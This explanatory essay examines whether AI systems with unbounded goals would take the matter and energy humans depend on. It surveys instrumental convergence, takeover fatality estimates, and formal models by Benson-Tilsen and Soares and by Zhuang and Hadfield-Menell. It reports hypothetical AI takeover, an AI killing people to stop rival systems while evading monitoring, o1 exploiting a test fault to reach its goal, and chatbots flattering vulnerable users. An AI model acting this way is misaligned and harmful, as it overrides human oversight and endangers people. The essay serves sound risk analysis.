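# Would AI systems with unlimited goals compete with humans for matter and energy?

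## What humans need, what exists, and what counts as competition

Humans need matter and energy for food, water, breathable air and a livable temperature, and machines need matter and energy to run. An artificial intelligence (AI) that could design and operate its own mines, factories and power plants could keep building for as long as it found material. Whether this would bring it into conflict with humans depends in part on its goal. Some goals give an AI no use for more material after a certain point, but an AI with an unlimited goal could always use more. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

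Writers on AI risk disagree about what would happen to humans in a world with very capable machines that pursue unlimited goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Some expect such a machine to leave humans nothing, without any malice, because everything humans use would serve its goal better in another form. Others reply that the universe is enormous and humans need very little of it, that few goals would require so much, or that even a faint reason to spare humans would be enough. The two sides sometimes mean different things by "everything", since someone who claims that an AI would take everything may have the galaxies in mind, while someone who denies it may be thinking of the Earth.

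### Rival resources

Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it prevents another's. A loaf of bread is rival, unlike its recipe, which any number of bakers can follow at once. Matter is also rival, since a kilogram of copper in a data centre can't be used in a hospital at the same time, though someone could later remove it and reuse it there. Usable energy is even more rival because using it is irreversible. Sunlight that has powered a computation leaves as low-temperature heat, which can't grow crops.

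Whether collecting sunlight deprives humans of it depends largely on where the collectors are. Solar panels on a lifeless asteroid take light from nobody. But a Dyson swarm around the Sun, a set of collectors that captures most or all of its light, would block the sunlight that reaches Earth's fields unless its builders left a gap.

Users of a rival good compete only when it is scarce, meaning that together they want more than there is, or more than they can reach at the time. Two villages that draw water from a large lake are using a rival good, but they may never leave each other short. Asteroids may hold more metal than humans and machines could use in centuries, but an AI that can't yet reach them would still compete with humans for the metal in the Earth's crust.

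An AI with an unlimited goal would need more matter and energy than any finite supply could provide, so resources would always be scarce. This makes competition with humans look unavoidable. But scarcity alone doesn't determine which resources the AI would use first, or whether taking the portion humans live on would be worth the effort.

### Losing an amount and losing a share

Suppose a farmer owns ten hectares of a 100-hectare island. The sea recedes and exposes another 9,900 hectares, and a neighbour claims all of them. The farmer's share of the island falls from 10% to 0.1%, but this is not an absolute loss, because he still owns ten hectares.

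The same could happen to humanity. Several writers expect advanced AI to bring a rapid expansion of AI-run mines, factories and power plants, first on Earth and then in space. If humans kept everything they now have while that expansion happened elsewhere, their share of the matter and energy in use would shrink towards zero, but nobody would go hungry because of it.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how a benevolent AI should divide its benefits among people. He argued that if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would secure a long and very good life. A tiny share would also be enough if the AI were not benevolent, but humans would have no assurance of getting it.

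A shrinking share of resources can harm a group even if the absolute amount it holds stays the same. If safety depends on relative strength, the group may keep what it has only as long as stronger parties let it. It also loses whatever it might have done with the resources that others took. But these harms are different from starvation and need a different argument.

### Three levels of human holdings

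Humans might keep one of three amounts of matter and energy. The smallest is enough food, water, air, warmth and room for people to stay alive, which a sealed habitat could in principle supply. The next is the Earth as a living planet, with its oceans, forests and climate, and the sunlight that drives them. The largest is a share of the resources beyond Earth, from the asteroids out to other galaxies.

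A claim can be true of one level and false of another. If machines took the Earth apart for its metal and kept a few thousand people in orbit, humans would survive, but most people would still call that a catastrophe. If it is true that an AI with all of space available would leave the Earth alone, then humans and the living planet would both survive, but humans might still never own an asteroid. Billions of people could go on living well on Earth even if humans lost every star but the Sun.

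The levels also differ in the kind of loss humans would suffer. Humans already have the means of survival and the living Earth, so losing either would leave them worse off than they are now. Beyond the Earth they have little besides satellites, some probes and equipment left on the Moon and Mars, so an AI that took the rest of the universe would deprive them of future opportunities. People who care a great deal about what humanity could one day build there may value those opportunities more than everything humans have now.

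### How much there is

*The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), gives the power available to a civilisation at several scales, from a planet up to the reachable universe. The reachable universe is the matter that a civilisation starting from Earth could still get to before cosmic expansion carries it out of range. The table compares these figures with the food energy that humanity needs.

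| Quantity | Power (watts) | Compared with the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight in the reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | | Ord |
| Output of the Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | one part in 10²⁰ | Ord |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | one part in 2 billion | Ord |
| World energy use | 1.2 × 10¹³ | one part in about 17,000 | Ord |
| Food energy of 8 billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ | one part in 15 | 100 watts per person |

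For the last row, a person who eats a little over 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use about 800 gigawatts. Actual needs are higher. Crops store only around one percent of the sunlight that falls on them, often less, so growing the food takes at least a hundred times as much energy in sunlight, and people also need warmth and clean water. Ord's figure for world energy use is rough and some years old, but doubling it would not change the overall comparison.

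Ord calls the reachable universe the "affectable universe". Space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. That is less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or roughly one part in 5 billion. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the total out of reach.

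These are upper limits, and the usable amount could be far smaller. A civilisation whose ships averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at light speed. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or plasma spread thinly between the galaxies. The calculation also assumes the standard cosmological model, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model.

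The table understates the supply in one respect, because it counts light, and stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their whole lives. Ord mentions that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, far more than the nuclear reactions in stars do. *On Eating the Sun* argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would have reason to turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers and the machinery and fuel to support them, probably within 10,000 years, since the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. Nobody has the technology to take a star apart, and the forecast is speculative. But if the Sun is more useful to an AI as raw material than as a source of light, the AI's plans would conflict with human use of even the small share of sunlight that reaches the Earth, however much sunlight is spare elsewhere.

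### Kinds of goal

A goal has *unbounded returns* in resources if more matter or energy always serves it better, with no upper limit on the value gained. A miser who values the millionth coin as much as the first has such a goal. A goal has *diminishing returns* if each further unit adds less value than the one before, though it may always add something. On a cold night, a second blanket helps less than the first, and a fifth hardly matters. A goal can have both features. If the miser instead gets the same satisfaction each time his hoard doubles, each coin adds less than the last, but his total satisfaction has no limit.

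A *bounded goal* is one whose value has a ceiling, though the value may approach that ceiling without ever reaching it. For example, a student may be revising for an exam with a top mark of 100, where every extra evening raises the expected mark by a little less. A *satiable goal* is one that a finite amount of resources satisfies completely, so that more adds nothing. If a letter needs one stamp, a second stamp doesn't help to post it. Both goals are limited, but only a satiable goal ensures that whoever has it will stop at some point. The student might keep revising, because each extra evening still helps a little.

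An AI is *indifferent* to humans if its goal assigns the same value to every state they might be in, including death. This definition doesn't involve amounts. A commuter who chooses trains purely by arrival time is indifferent to the colour of the seats, and he will sit on red ones every day if the train that has them arrives earlier. Similarly, an indifferent AI would not necessarily leave people alone. How it treated them would depend on what its goal gave it reason to do with the place where they live.

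*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) defines an agent as indifferent to a region of the universe if the agent's utility, the number that measures how well an outcome serves its goal, does not vary with the region's state. An agent with any shape of goal can be indifferent to a region or to humans. A machine may be indifferent to humans even if its goal is satiable, and it may place some value on them even if its returns are unbounded.

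### Why resources serve most goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. Most people want money instrumentally, for example. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some instrumental goals, including acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Matter and energy are useful for so many goals because an AI with mature technology could turn them into computers that let it think faster or for longer, into backups and defences, or directly into whatever it values. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued more abstractly that resources can only add to what an agent is able to do, so having them is never a disadvantage.

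Bostrom argued that an AI could use more than a planet's worth of material for extra computation and security, even if there were no other agents for it to impress or influence. Humans accumulate wealth far beyond their needs largely for those social reasons, but he rejected the conclusion that an AI without them might be satisfied with enough hardware to run its own mind. He added that once an AI could build self-copying space probes, it could acquire further resources with almost no effort.

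He also noted that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily acquire or use more resources, or for one surrounded by equally powerful rivals. The thesis therefore implies that most agents have some reason to acquire resources, but how strong that reason is, and whether anything outweighs it, varies from case to case.

### Where the argument came from

The oldest example in the literature comes from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take it from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. A single proof would complete this goal, so its returns are bounded, but the Earth is still in danger because nobody knows in advance how much computing the proof would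 take.

Bostrom's paperclip machine followed in 2003, in the same essay on ethics as his remark about tiny shares. In his example, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goal of a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The machine then converts first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom had used the same machine a few pages earlier to show that an artificial mind could have a completely arbitrary goal. He did not argue in either place for why the machine would start with Earth or why it would leave nothing over.

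The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. He called such tendencies "drives", and liked to illustrate the argument with a chess-playing robot because chess sounds harmless. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a presentation, Omohundro (2009) lists space, time, free energy and matter as the resources such systems would seek. He adds that the systems would have no particular concern for whom they hurt in getting these resources.

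In a later version of the argument on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2013), the chess robot breaks into computers and robs banks. He also argues there that an agent that gets resources early can use them for longer and can keep others from using them. The second advantage exists only because the resources are rival.

In a well-known line from a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He later made the same point in a list of propositions that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered. The list says that leaving humans alive has an opportunity cost, which is the paperclips that a paperclip maximiser could have made from their atoms.

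All human bodies together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI system would give up very little matter by leaving them alone. It would give up much more by preserving the farmland, sunlight and mild temperatures that keep people alive, so the argument that AI would compete with humans is stronger when it is about these resources.

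## The case that an indifferent AI would take what humans use

An AI would take farmland and sunlight from humans only if it had a use for them and no sufficient reason to hold back. The argument that an indifferent AI would do so has four premises:

1. The AI has at least one goal with unbounded returns in resources.
2. The AI is indifferent to humans.
3. The AI can take the resources that humans use for less than those resources yield.
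4. Nothing outside the AI, such as a punishment or the loss of a useful trading partner, makes taking them costly.

The conclusion is that the AI takes them.

The argument does not require the AI to be hostile or its goal to look opposed to human goals. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people are probably still at odds if either project might fail for lack of energy.

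The argument also doesn't depend on the size of the universe. An AI would gain from taking a resource if it yields more than collecting it uses up, and having other resources elsewhere usually changes neither amount.

The argument depends mostly on the AI being indifferent to humans and facing no outside deterrent. An open-ended goal gives the AI some reason to take another field, and easy collection makes it worthwhile, but the gain might be very small. Concern for the people who eat from the field could outweigh that gain, and so could the risk of retaliation. Without either, even a tiny gain is enough reason for the AI to take the field.

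### A single open-ended goal

The paperclip machine has one simple goal, but the argument also covers more complicated minds. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue this in *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People want only so much oxygen, but many would keep accepting more wealth, or more chances to improve the world, as long as these came easily. Someone with both kinds of preference is never satisfied overall. Likewise, an AI with thousands of goals would still have a use for everything left over after meeting the others if just one of them could never be satisfied.

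In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that a goal covering the whole world is simpler than one limited in space, time and effort. If training gives an AI a jumble of a hundred goals that nobody chose, he thinks at least one will probably lack such limits. He also gives a commercial reason to expect unlimited goals. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another.

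As evidence that companies already train tenacious systems, he cites a test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test had prevented the program from starting. The model searched its surroundings, found a second fault that let it start programs itself, and launched the target program with a command that printed the text. This is good evidence of persistence but much weaker evidence of an unlimited goal, because a system could tenaciously pursue a piece of text and stop once it had retrieved it.

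### Harvesting both

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI could take energy from the Earth as well as from the Sun or the asteroids, because "it can just harvest both". This is his answer to the objection that the AI would leave people alone because there is far more energy elsewhere. Harvesting the Earth's plants and animals would be worthwhile if they contain more energy than it takes to get at them, and Soares thinks they contain plenty.

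An AI could also kill humans without targeting them or touching anything on Earth. Soares writes that the Earth would freeze over if the AI enclosed the Sun in a Dyson swarm or took the Sun apart.

Whether the Earth would freeze depends on what the AI does with the energy. A swarm must radiate away whatever energy it doesn't store, so a planet outside it might still receive a lot of warmth as infrared. But plants can't grow on infrared, so people would lose their food even if the oceans stayed liquid. Yudkowsky allows for this when he asks whether an AI would leave the Earth some sunlight "not transformed to infrared". If the AI dismantled the Sun for its matter, the Earth would lose the warmth too.

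Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Soares's essay, found another route more plausible and much more important. He argued that rapid industrial growth could wreck the Earth's climate as a by-product, heating the planet long before anyone could freeze it by enclosing the Sun. In both cases, the harm would come from what the AI was building rather than from any interest in human bodies.

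Soares gave a version of the argument on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He said that an AI with strange goals could probably achieve them more fully by collecting more sunlight and running more computers, and that people would die in the process, as ants do when a skyscraper is built.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the example of chimpanzees, which are endangered although many people try to protect them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. Humans already have plenty of land, but they clear the chimpanzees' forests because they can use more land and wood. The example shows that great damage doesn't require ill will, but not that the damage would be total, since chimpanzees still exist. However, chimpanzees have human protectors, and nobody would protect humans in the same way if every powerful AI were indifferent.

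### The billionaire and the $77

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argues against the claim, common among people who want faster AI development, that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is big. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun that left a gap for the Earth's sunlight would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its energy. The same fraction of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault's wealth alone doesn't lead him to give someone $77, and Yudkowsky argues that abundant energy alone wouldn't lead a superintelligence to spare the Earth's sunlight.

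The analogy shows that wealth alone is no reason to give any of it away. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, since a person with far less money could buy the same cookie. Random generosity would hardly make the purchase more likely, because Arnault could make a little over 2 billion gifts of $77 before his money ran out, and there are many more possible things to spend it on.

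Yudkowsky says he isn't using the analogy to claim that Arnault has never done any good, or to prove that an AI wouldn't want to keep people alive. He does believe an AI wouldn't want this, but calls that "a different and longer argument". If an AI did want to keep people alive, he adds, the solar system would not need to be large, because the sunlight that already falls on the Earth carries far more energy than human bodies need.

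This goes slightly too far, because wealth affects how strong a wish has to be for someone to act on it. Someone who would never give a stranger a tenth of his income might readily give one part in 2 billion. Similarly, an AI with the solar system's resources would still need a motive to leave humans what they use, but a very weak one could be enough.

The analogy is also about Arnault not giving strangers $77, whereas an AI would have to take away sunlight that already reaches the Earth. Arnault doesn't steal $77 from strangers, even though it would make him slightly richer, probably in part because of the law and ordinary regard for other people. The argument assumes an AI that neither would restrain.

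### Removing a threat

Soares gives another reason an AI might kill humans, unrelated to the resources they use. People who had built one superintelligence could build a second, which might compete with the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch for every attempt to build a rival while clever people tried to evade its monitoring. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another supplement to the book, he and Yudkowsky call this urgent for the AI because it would have to act before humans built a rival. That deadline might even force a young AI to act prematurely.

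An AI that feared a rival would endanger humans differently from one that wanted resources. The fearful AI would have most reason to attack while it was still weak, and it would target people and their computers, so forests and oceans might survive. An AI that wanted resources would become more dangerous as its industry grew, and it would keep taking sunlight and land long after humans could no longer threaten it.

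The threat of a rival AI and the competition for resources call for different replies. Plentiful energy in space doesn't make a rival less dangerous, and an AI that needed only one power station might still act to stop a rival from seizing it. But an AI could remove that threat without killing anyone, by taking away the chips and factories needed to build a rival. People would still use land and sunlight, so this would not end the competition for resources.

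One commenter on Soares's essay argued that an AI could keep people under control with several superintelligent police for every human, which would not take much energy compared with keeping a human body alive. Christiano thought killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that a very powerful one could make humans almost harmless using less than a trillionth of its resources. If they are right, fear of a rival would give an AI a strong reason to kill people only while it was still struggling for power.

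In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) makes rough guesses about how likely each cause of death is after an AI takeover. By a takeover he means that misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' intentions, gain effectively all power without human consent. He puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25%, of which industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he gives a 5% chance that violence used to gain or keep power will. He gives about 4% to AIs that actively want humans dead or want to do something just as bad to them.

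The two largest causes are much closer in the number of deaths expected. Greenblatt expects industrial expansion to kill about 30% of people on average, and where it doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the exact figures matter less than his view that the takeover could kill billions of people but is less likely than industrial expansion to kill everyone.

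*John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues, against Greenblatt, that people would fight back if factories began to destroy their surroundings, so they are unlikely to die as bystanders. Their resistance would turn a dispute over land or climate into a war, so Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. This objection doesn't apply if the AI already has complete control before the expansion starts, as Greenblatt's definition of takeover largely assumes.

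### Whether the conclusion follows

If all four premises are true, an AI that always does whatever best serves its goals will take what humans use, because doing so helps a little and the AI has no reason not to. Soares and Benson-Tilsen had earlier proved a version of this for a simplified model. But the premises don't establish when the AI would do this. An AI with only a few robots would have to decide where to send them first, and a desert might be more useful than a city. The point about harvesting both implies only that the AI would eventually harvest the city too.

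Yudkowsky and Soares expect competition with humans to come early, because the AI would start on Earth. Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would have to launch its first probes from here, and they think the most straightforward way to do that would use up the Earth's resources and leave it uninhabitable. Their claim about how the probes would be launched is about engineering and doesn't follow from the AI's indifference to humans.

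The inference also requires an AI that pursues even small gains. People and organisations rarely act on very small priorities that are unlike the rest of their work, even when these would take few resources. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with a slight wish to keep humans alive might never act on it for the same reason, though he thinks this unlikely. An indifferent AI could likewise pass up a small gain from destroying humans.

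Neglect would protect humans only from harms that take the AI extra effort. Harvesting every forest for its energy is a separate project, which an AI might not bother with. But a complete Dyson swarm would shade the Earth unless its builders planned a gap, and factories would heat the planet unless somebody limited their number. An AI that never thought about humans would kill them in either case. Freezing the Earth by blocking sunlight is therefore a stronger example than harvesting the biosphere, because it doesn't require the AI to pursue small gains.

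The premise about outside costs is just as necessary. The economist Henry Thompson shows this with a simple model in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The AI in his model gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, humans can do nothing or pay to punish it.

The AI does best if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, second best if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals and is punished. So it buys the zinc if it expects humans to punish theft, which they will do if punishing leaves them better off than accepting the theft. The humans in this model are safe from theft even though the AI doesn't care about them.

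Thompson then considers an AI too strong for humans to punish. He argues that humans would face the worst outcome only if they also had nowhere to flee and the AI gave little weight to the future. These protections depend on the AI wanting something that humans produce. If the AI could get more by using humans' land and sunlight directly, it would have no reason to preserve them as producers, even if it were patient.

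### The dispute over indifference

Greenblatt and Christiano both reject the view that extinction is nearly certain, but they largely accept the argument in its conditional form. Greenblatt writes that if AIs had effectively all power, didn't care about keeping humans alive and had no outside incentive to do so, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he rejects the claim that a takeover would probably create those conditions. He thinks an AI could be misaligned enough to seize power and still have some reason to keep people alive, whether its own preferences or a deal with someone else who cared.

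Christiano accepted that an AI might not care about humans at all and might kill them for resources, but he thought other causes of death were more likely, especially war between powerful AI systems. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%, rather than 99%. If sparing people takes almost no resources, even a slight preference about whether humans survive could decide the outcome, and Christiano knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would rule out such a preference. The AI could also slightly prefer that humans were gone.

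Soares replied that his essay was only about an utterly indifferent AI, and he added a sentence at the top to make this clear. He believes for other reasons that developers are likely to end up with such an AI. He wrote that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as fully aligning it, which means giving it the goals its developers intend. He and Yudkowsky add in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI with some concern for people might still alter them to suit its other preferences.

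Philosophers have questioned the broader argument that humans would lose everything because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The broader argument therefore needs a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things such as power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Svarc makes a similar point in *Defending Alignment*. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest.

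Both are right that the usefulness of resources doesn't determine how far an agent will go to get them. But the premises of the four-premise argument do address this. An AI with an unbounded goal never has enough, and an indifferent AI lacks the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. Their objection to this argument is therefore a demand for evidence that real AI systems would fit the premises.

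Thorstad also points out that an AI that values humans somewhat could be just as dangerous as an indifferent one, if it valued its other goals so much more that its potential gains outweighed the loss of humans. He doubts that training will produce either kind of AI. He accepts that training can go wrong, and cites a simple agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but ended up collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he finds no known failure nearly as severe as the ones that would produce such AIs, and many of the examples involve very simple systems.

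He argues that language models already understand moral limits that their instructions leave out. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o replied that it would not, and that its purpose would be to save lives.

Soares doesn't accept answers of this kind as evidence of what a model would do. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he described chatbots that encourage users who are losing touch with reality. The same chatbots say that such a person should get some sleep when asked about the situation in the abstract, but in a real conversation they may tell him that he is the chosen one. An indifferent AI could also answer Thorstad's question correctly, since it could know that people would object to something without caring whether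 they do. But flattering a vulnerable user doesn't show that a chatbot is completely indifferent, because it may give some weight to his welfare and more to his approval.

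## A formal model of an agent that strips regions it does not value

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered him with a mathematical model of an agent that can take resources from places it doesn't care about. They admit that the proofs are easy, and that readers who already accept the informal argument will find the results trivial. But the model lets us calculate how much an agent would have to care about a region to leave it alone.

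### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into n regions. Region i has a state sᵢ, which could record whether it contains a forest, a city or a field of solar panels. At each time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. The resources in a region determine which actions the agent can choose there. The action changes the region's state. It may also use up resources, return them or produce new ones.

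A resource is anything that gives the agent more actions to choose from, so the term covers machines and techniques as well as energy and matter. The model can also represent space travel by giving the agent's actions in a distant region no effect until the agent obtains and spends the resources that stand for a spacecraft.

The agent cares only about the state of the universe after the last step. Its utility is a sum over regions:

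U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent knows how every action will turn out, and it follows a strategy that gives the highest total. Since only the final state counts, it has no reason to hurry, so the model doesn't determine whether the agent would start or end by taking what humans use.

In the model, regions affect each other only through the agent's stock of resources, an assumption that Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede is not entirely realistic. A factory in one region can't heat the air in the next, for example. The model therefore covers an agent that takes resources from humans on purpose, but not one that shades or overheats the Earth as a by-product of building elsewhere.

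### Three theorems about cheap lunches

The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a plan for one region that returns at least the resources it borrows at every step and returns more at some step. A plan that borrows nothing is a *free lunch*. Their example of a cheap lunch is solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it and keep producing. Strictly, panels fit the definition only if they return that energy within one step of the model, since a cheap lunch can't run a deficit at any step. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with the agent's plans for other regions if it borrows only resources that those plans leave idle.

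Let h be the human region, and suppose the agent is indifferent to it, so Uₕ has the same value in every state. By Theorem 1, if the agent has an optimal strategy and h contains a cheap lunch compatible with it, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from h. Taking them leaves the agent no worse off in other regions, and nothing that happens in h affects its utility. If the agent has no use for the extra resources, however, leaving h alone would be just as good.

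Theorem 2 adds a use for them. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from h. Let v be its utility from those regions if it follows a plan that runs on the proceeds of a compatible cheap lunch in h. Then:

If v > u, every optimal strategy takes resources from h.

Uₕ has a constant value, c. If the agent eats the lunch and follows the plan, its total utility is v + c. If it takes nothing from h, it must manage the other regions without h's resources, so its total utility is at most u + c. Since v is greater than u, no strategy that takes nothing from h can be optimal.

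Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the human region. Let Δ be the difference between the values of Uₕ in the agent's favourite state of h and in its least favourite. Then:

If v > u + Δ, every optimal strategy takes resources from h.

By taking the resources, the agent loses at most Δ, the difference in value between its favourite and least favourite states of h. If it gains more than Δ elsewhere, it takes them.

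In all three theorems, "takes resources" means that at least one action in h yields something new. One solar panel in an empty desert would be enough, and the people in the region might never notice it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a much stronger claim in their introduction, that intelligent agents will tend to seize all available resources. The theorems come closer to this claim if we divide the human region into fields and treat each one as its own region. An indifferent agent then takes something from every field whose resources would still improve its best plan. The number of such fields depends on how much the agent can use, and an agent with an unlimited goal can always use more.

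*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of the result, includes the condition that the resources must be worth more than the resources used to extract them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the Earth easily meets this condition. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about 100 million joules. Burning everything alive on a piece of land would therefore yield about ten days' worth of sunlight, and only once. By these figures, an agent would gain far more energy by covering the land with solar collectors than by burning its forests.

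### Four human bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn any 0 or 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. At the end it counts the 1s in each region, multiplies each count by that region's weight and adds up the results.

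Suppose the human region holds four 1s, each with weight w, and a second region holds four 0s, where a 1 would have weight 1. If the agent spares the humans, it must get its energy from the second region, so it burns two of the 0s to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four human bits, it can turn all four 0s into 1s. It could also burn two human bits and one of the 0s to turn the other three 0s into 1s. The table gives the agent's total utility in each case.

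| Weight of a human 1 | Spares all four | Burns two | Burns all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The agent burns all the human bits if its weight w is below 0.5 and none if w is above 0.5. Burning four human bits produces two extra 1s in the other region, so each bit is worth 0.5 as fuel. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. Here u = 2, v = 4 and Δ = 4w, so v > u + Δ exactly when w < 0.5. An agent with a weight of 0.49 therefore burns all the human bits, as an indifferent agent would, even though it places some value on humans.

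Now suppose the other region holds a million 0s instead of four. The agent ends up with 500,000 1s there if it spares the humans and 500,002 if it burns their bits. It still gains only two, so the threshold is still 0.5 and the larger universe doesn't make the agent any more willing to leave the humans alone.

An agent could spare the humans even if almost everything it values is in the other region. It has to value a human bit at least half as much as a bit elsewhere, which seems like a lot for each bit. At that weight of 0.5, though, the whole human region adds only 2 to a total of about half a million, or four parts in a million of everything the agent values.

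The threshold also depends on how much other fuel the agent has. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume in this example that an agent indifferent to the human region values every other region. Suppose instead that the universe also contains a barren region of four bits with weight 0, and that the valued region again holds four 0s. The agent can burn the barren bits to set every 0 it cares about to 1, so it has no use for the human bits, and any weight above zero on the human region protects them. If the valued region holds eight 0s, the barren bits are not enough. The agent then ends up with six 1s in the valued region if it spares the humans and eight if it burns their bits, so the threshold is 0.5 again. Spare resources elsewhere protect the humans here only if they are enough for everything the agent wants to do.

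### A high weight on the wrong state

At a weight of 2, the agent spares the four human bits because it values 1s and the humans already have them. Suppose instead that the humans want their region to read 1, 0, 1, 0, and that it does. If the agent leaves the region alone, it gets 4 from it and 2 from the other region, for a total of 6. But it can burn three 0s in the other region to get three units of energy. If it uses two units to turn the humans' 0s into 1s, which destroys their pattern, and the third to turn the last 0 in the other region into a 1, its total rises to 9.

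The agent would also destroy the pattern at a lower weight. If it burned the humans' two 0s for energy, it would have three 1s in the other region instead of two, and it would lose nothing it values. So at any weight, it does better by destroying the pattern. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved the general version: if the agent gives the human region any positive weight, it leaves at most one 0 there and burns or overwrites the rest.

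In this model, an agent's concern for a region protects humans only if the agent values the state that they want. A gardener who loves roses will dig up a neighbour's vegetables to plant them, and the more he cares about the plot, the more he will dig up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect real AI systems to resemble the gardener, because human preferences are complicated and an AI's preferences would be independent of them. They cite other writers for this assumption about AI development, which the model does not prove.

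### Goals that leave out something people value

In the Bit Universe, nobody chooses the agent's goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) starts with a well-meaning person who chooses the goal but can't list everything that people care about.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, such as health or leisure, and people always want more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so raising one eventually requires lowering another. Each attribute k can't fall below a minimum, bₖ. The designer gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal.

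Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state s*, then every attribute k that the goal omits ends up at its minimum:

s*ₖ = bₖ

To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal includes. That would be better by the robot's measure, so the robot can't have reached its best state yet.

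The result requires that the robot's goal stay fixed and that more of anything the goal mentions always raise the robot's score. The score can have an upper limit, as long as a little more still raises it near that limit. A robot whose goal can be fully satisfied might stop before it changed the omitted attributes.

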